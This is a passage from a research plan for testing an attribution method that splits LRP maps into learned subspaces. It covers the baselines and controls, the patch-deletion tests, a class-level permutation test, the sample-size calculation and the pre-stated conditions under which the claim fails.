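| Controls | Random order; random split; split learned from activations alone; four most relevant channels; gradient times input; occlusion |
| Intervention | Cover patches with the average colour in 20 steps; repeat with black and with a blurred image |
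| Tuning | Up to 20 settings per method, chosen by deletion area on the tuning images |
| Seeds | Three per learned or random split, averaged for each image before testing |
| Smallest difference that matters | 0.3 logits in average deletion area |

The subspace method ranks each patch by its largest score across the four subspace maps. This gives it a single ranking, so every method covers the same number of patches at each step. The random split and the split learned from activations use the same rule. The four subspace maps add up to the LRP map, so the LRP map also serves as the unsplit baseline. Integrated gradients uses each test's replacement image as its reference value, so any circularity helps a baseline rather than the new method.

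For each test image, the researcher subtracts the new method's area from the baseline's, so a positive difference favours the new method. Images of one class are not independent because they share subspaces, so the researcher averages the differences within each class. For the paired test, the researcher randomly flips the signs of the 50 class averages 10,000 times and counts how often the overall average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Resampling the classes gives a 95 percent confidence interval.

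The number of classes needed is roughly

((1.96 + 1.28) · s / δ)²

where s is the standard deviation of the class averages, δ is the smallest difference that matters, and the two constants correspond to a 5 percent significance level and a 90 percent chance of detecting δ. If the tuning images suggest that s is 0.6, the formula gives 42 classes, so 50 leaves a small margin.

The new method must beat both main baselines, so each of those tests can use the 5 percent level without correction. The six comparisons with controls need Holm's correction. Testing each ranking on 600 images with three replacements takes 36,000 forward passes. Learning the subspaces takes about 25 hours on one graphics card, based on the ten minutes per class that Chormai and colleagues reported for a layer of this size.

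The claim fails if the new method doesn't significantly beat both LRP and integrated gradients when patches are filled with the average colour, regardless of the results on other metrics. If it beats both but the whole confidence interval lies below 0.3, the gain is too small to justify the 25 hours. If a random split does as well, the gain comes from taking the largest of four scores, not from the learned subspaces. If the split learned from activations does as well, the method doesn't need information about the output. If the lead disappears with black or blurred patches, the researcher can claim an advantage only for the average colour.
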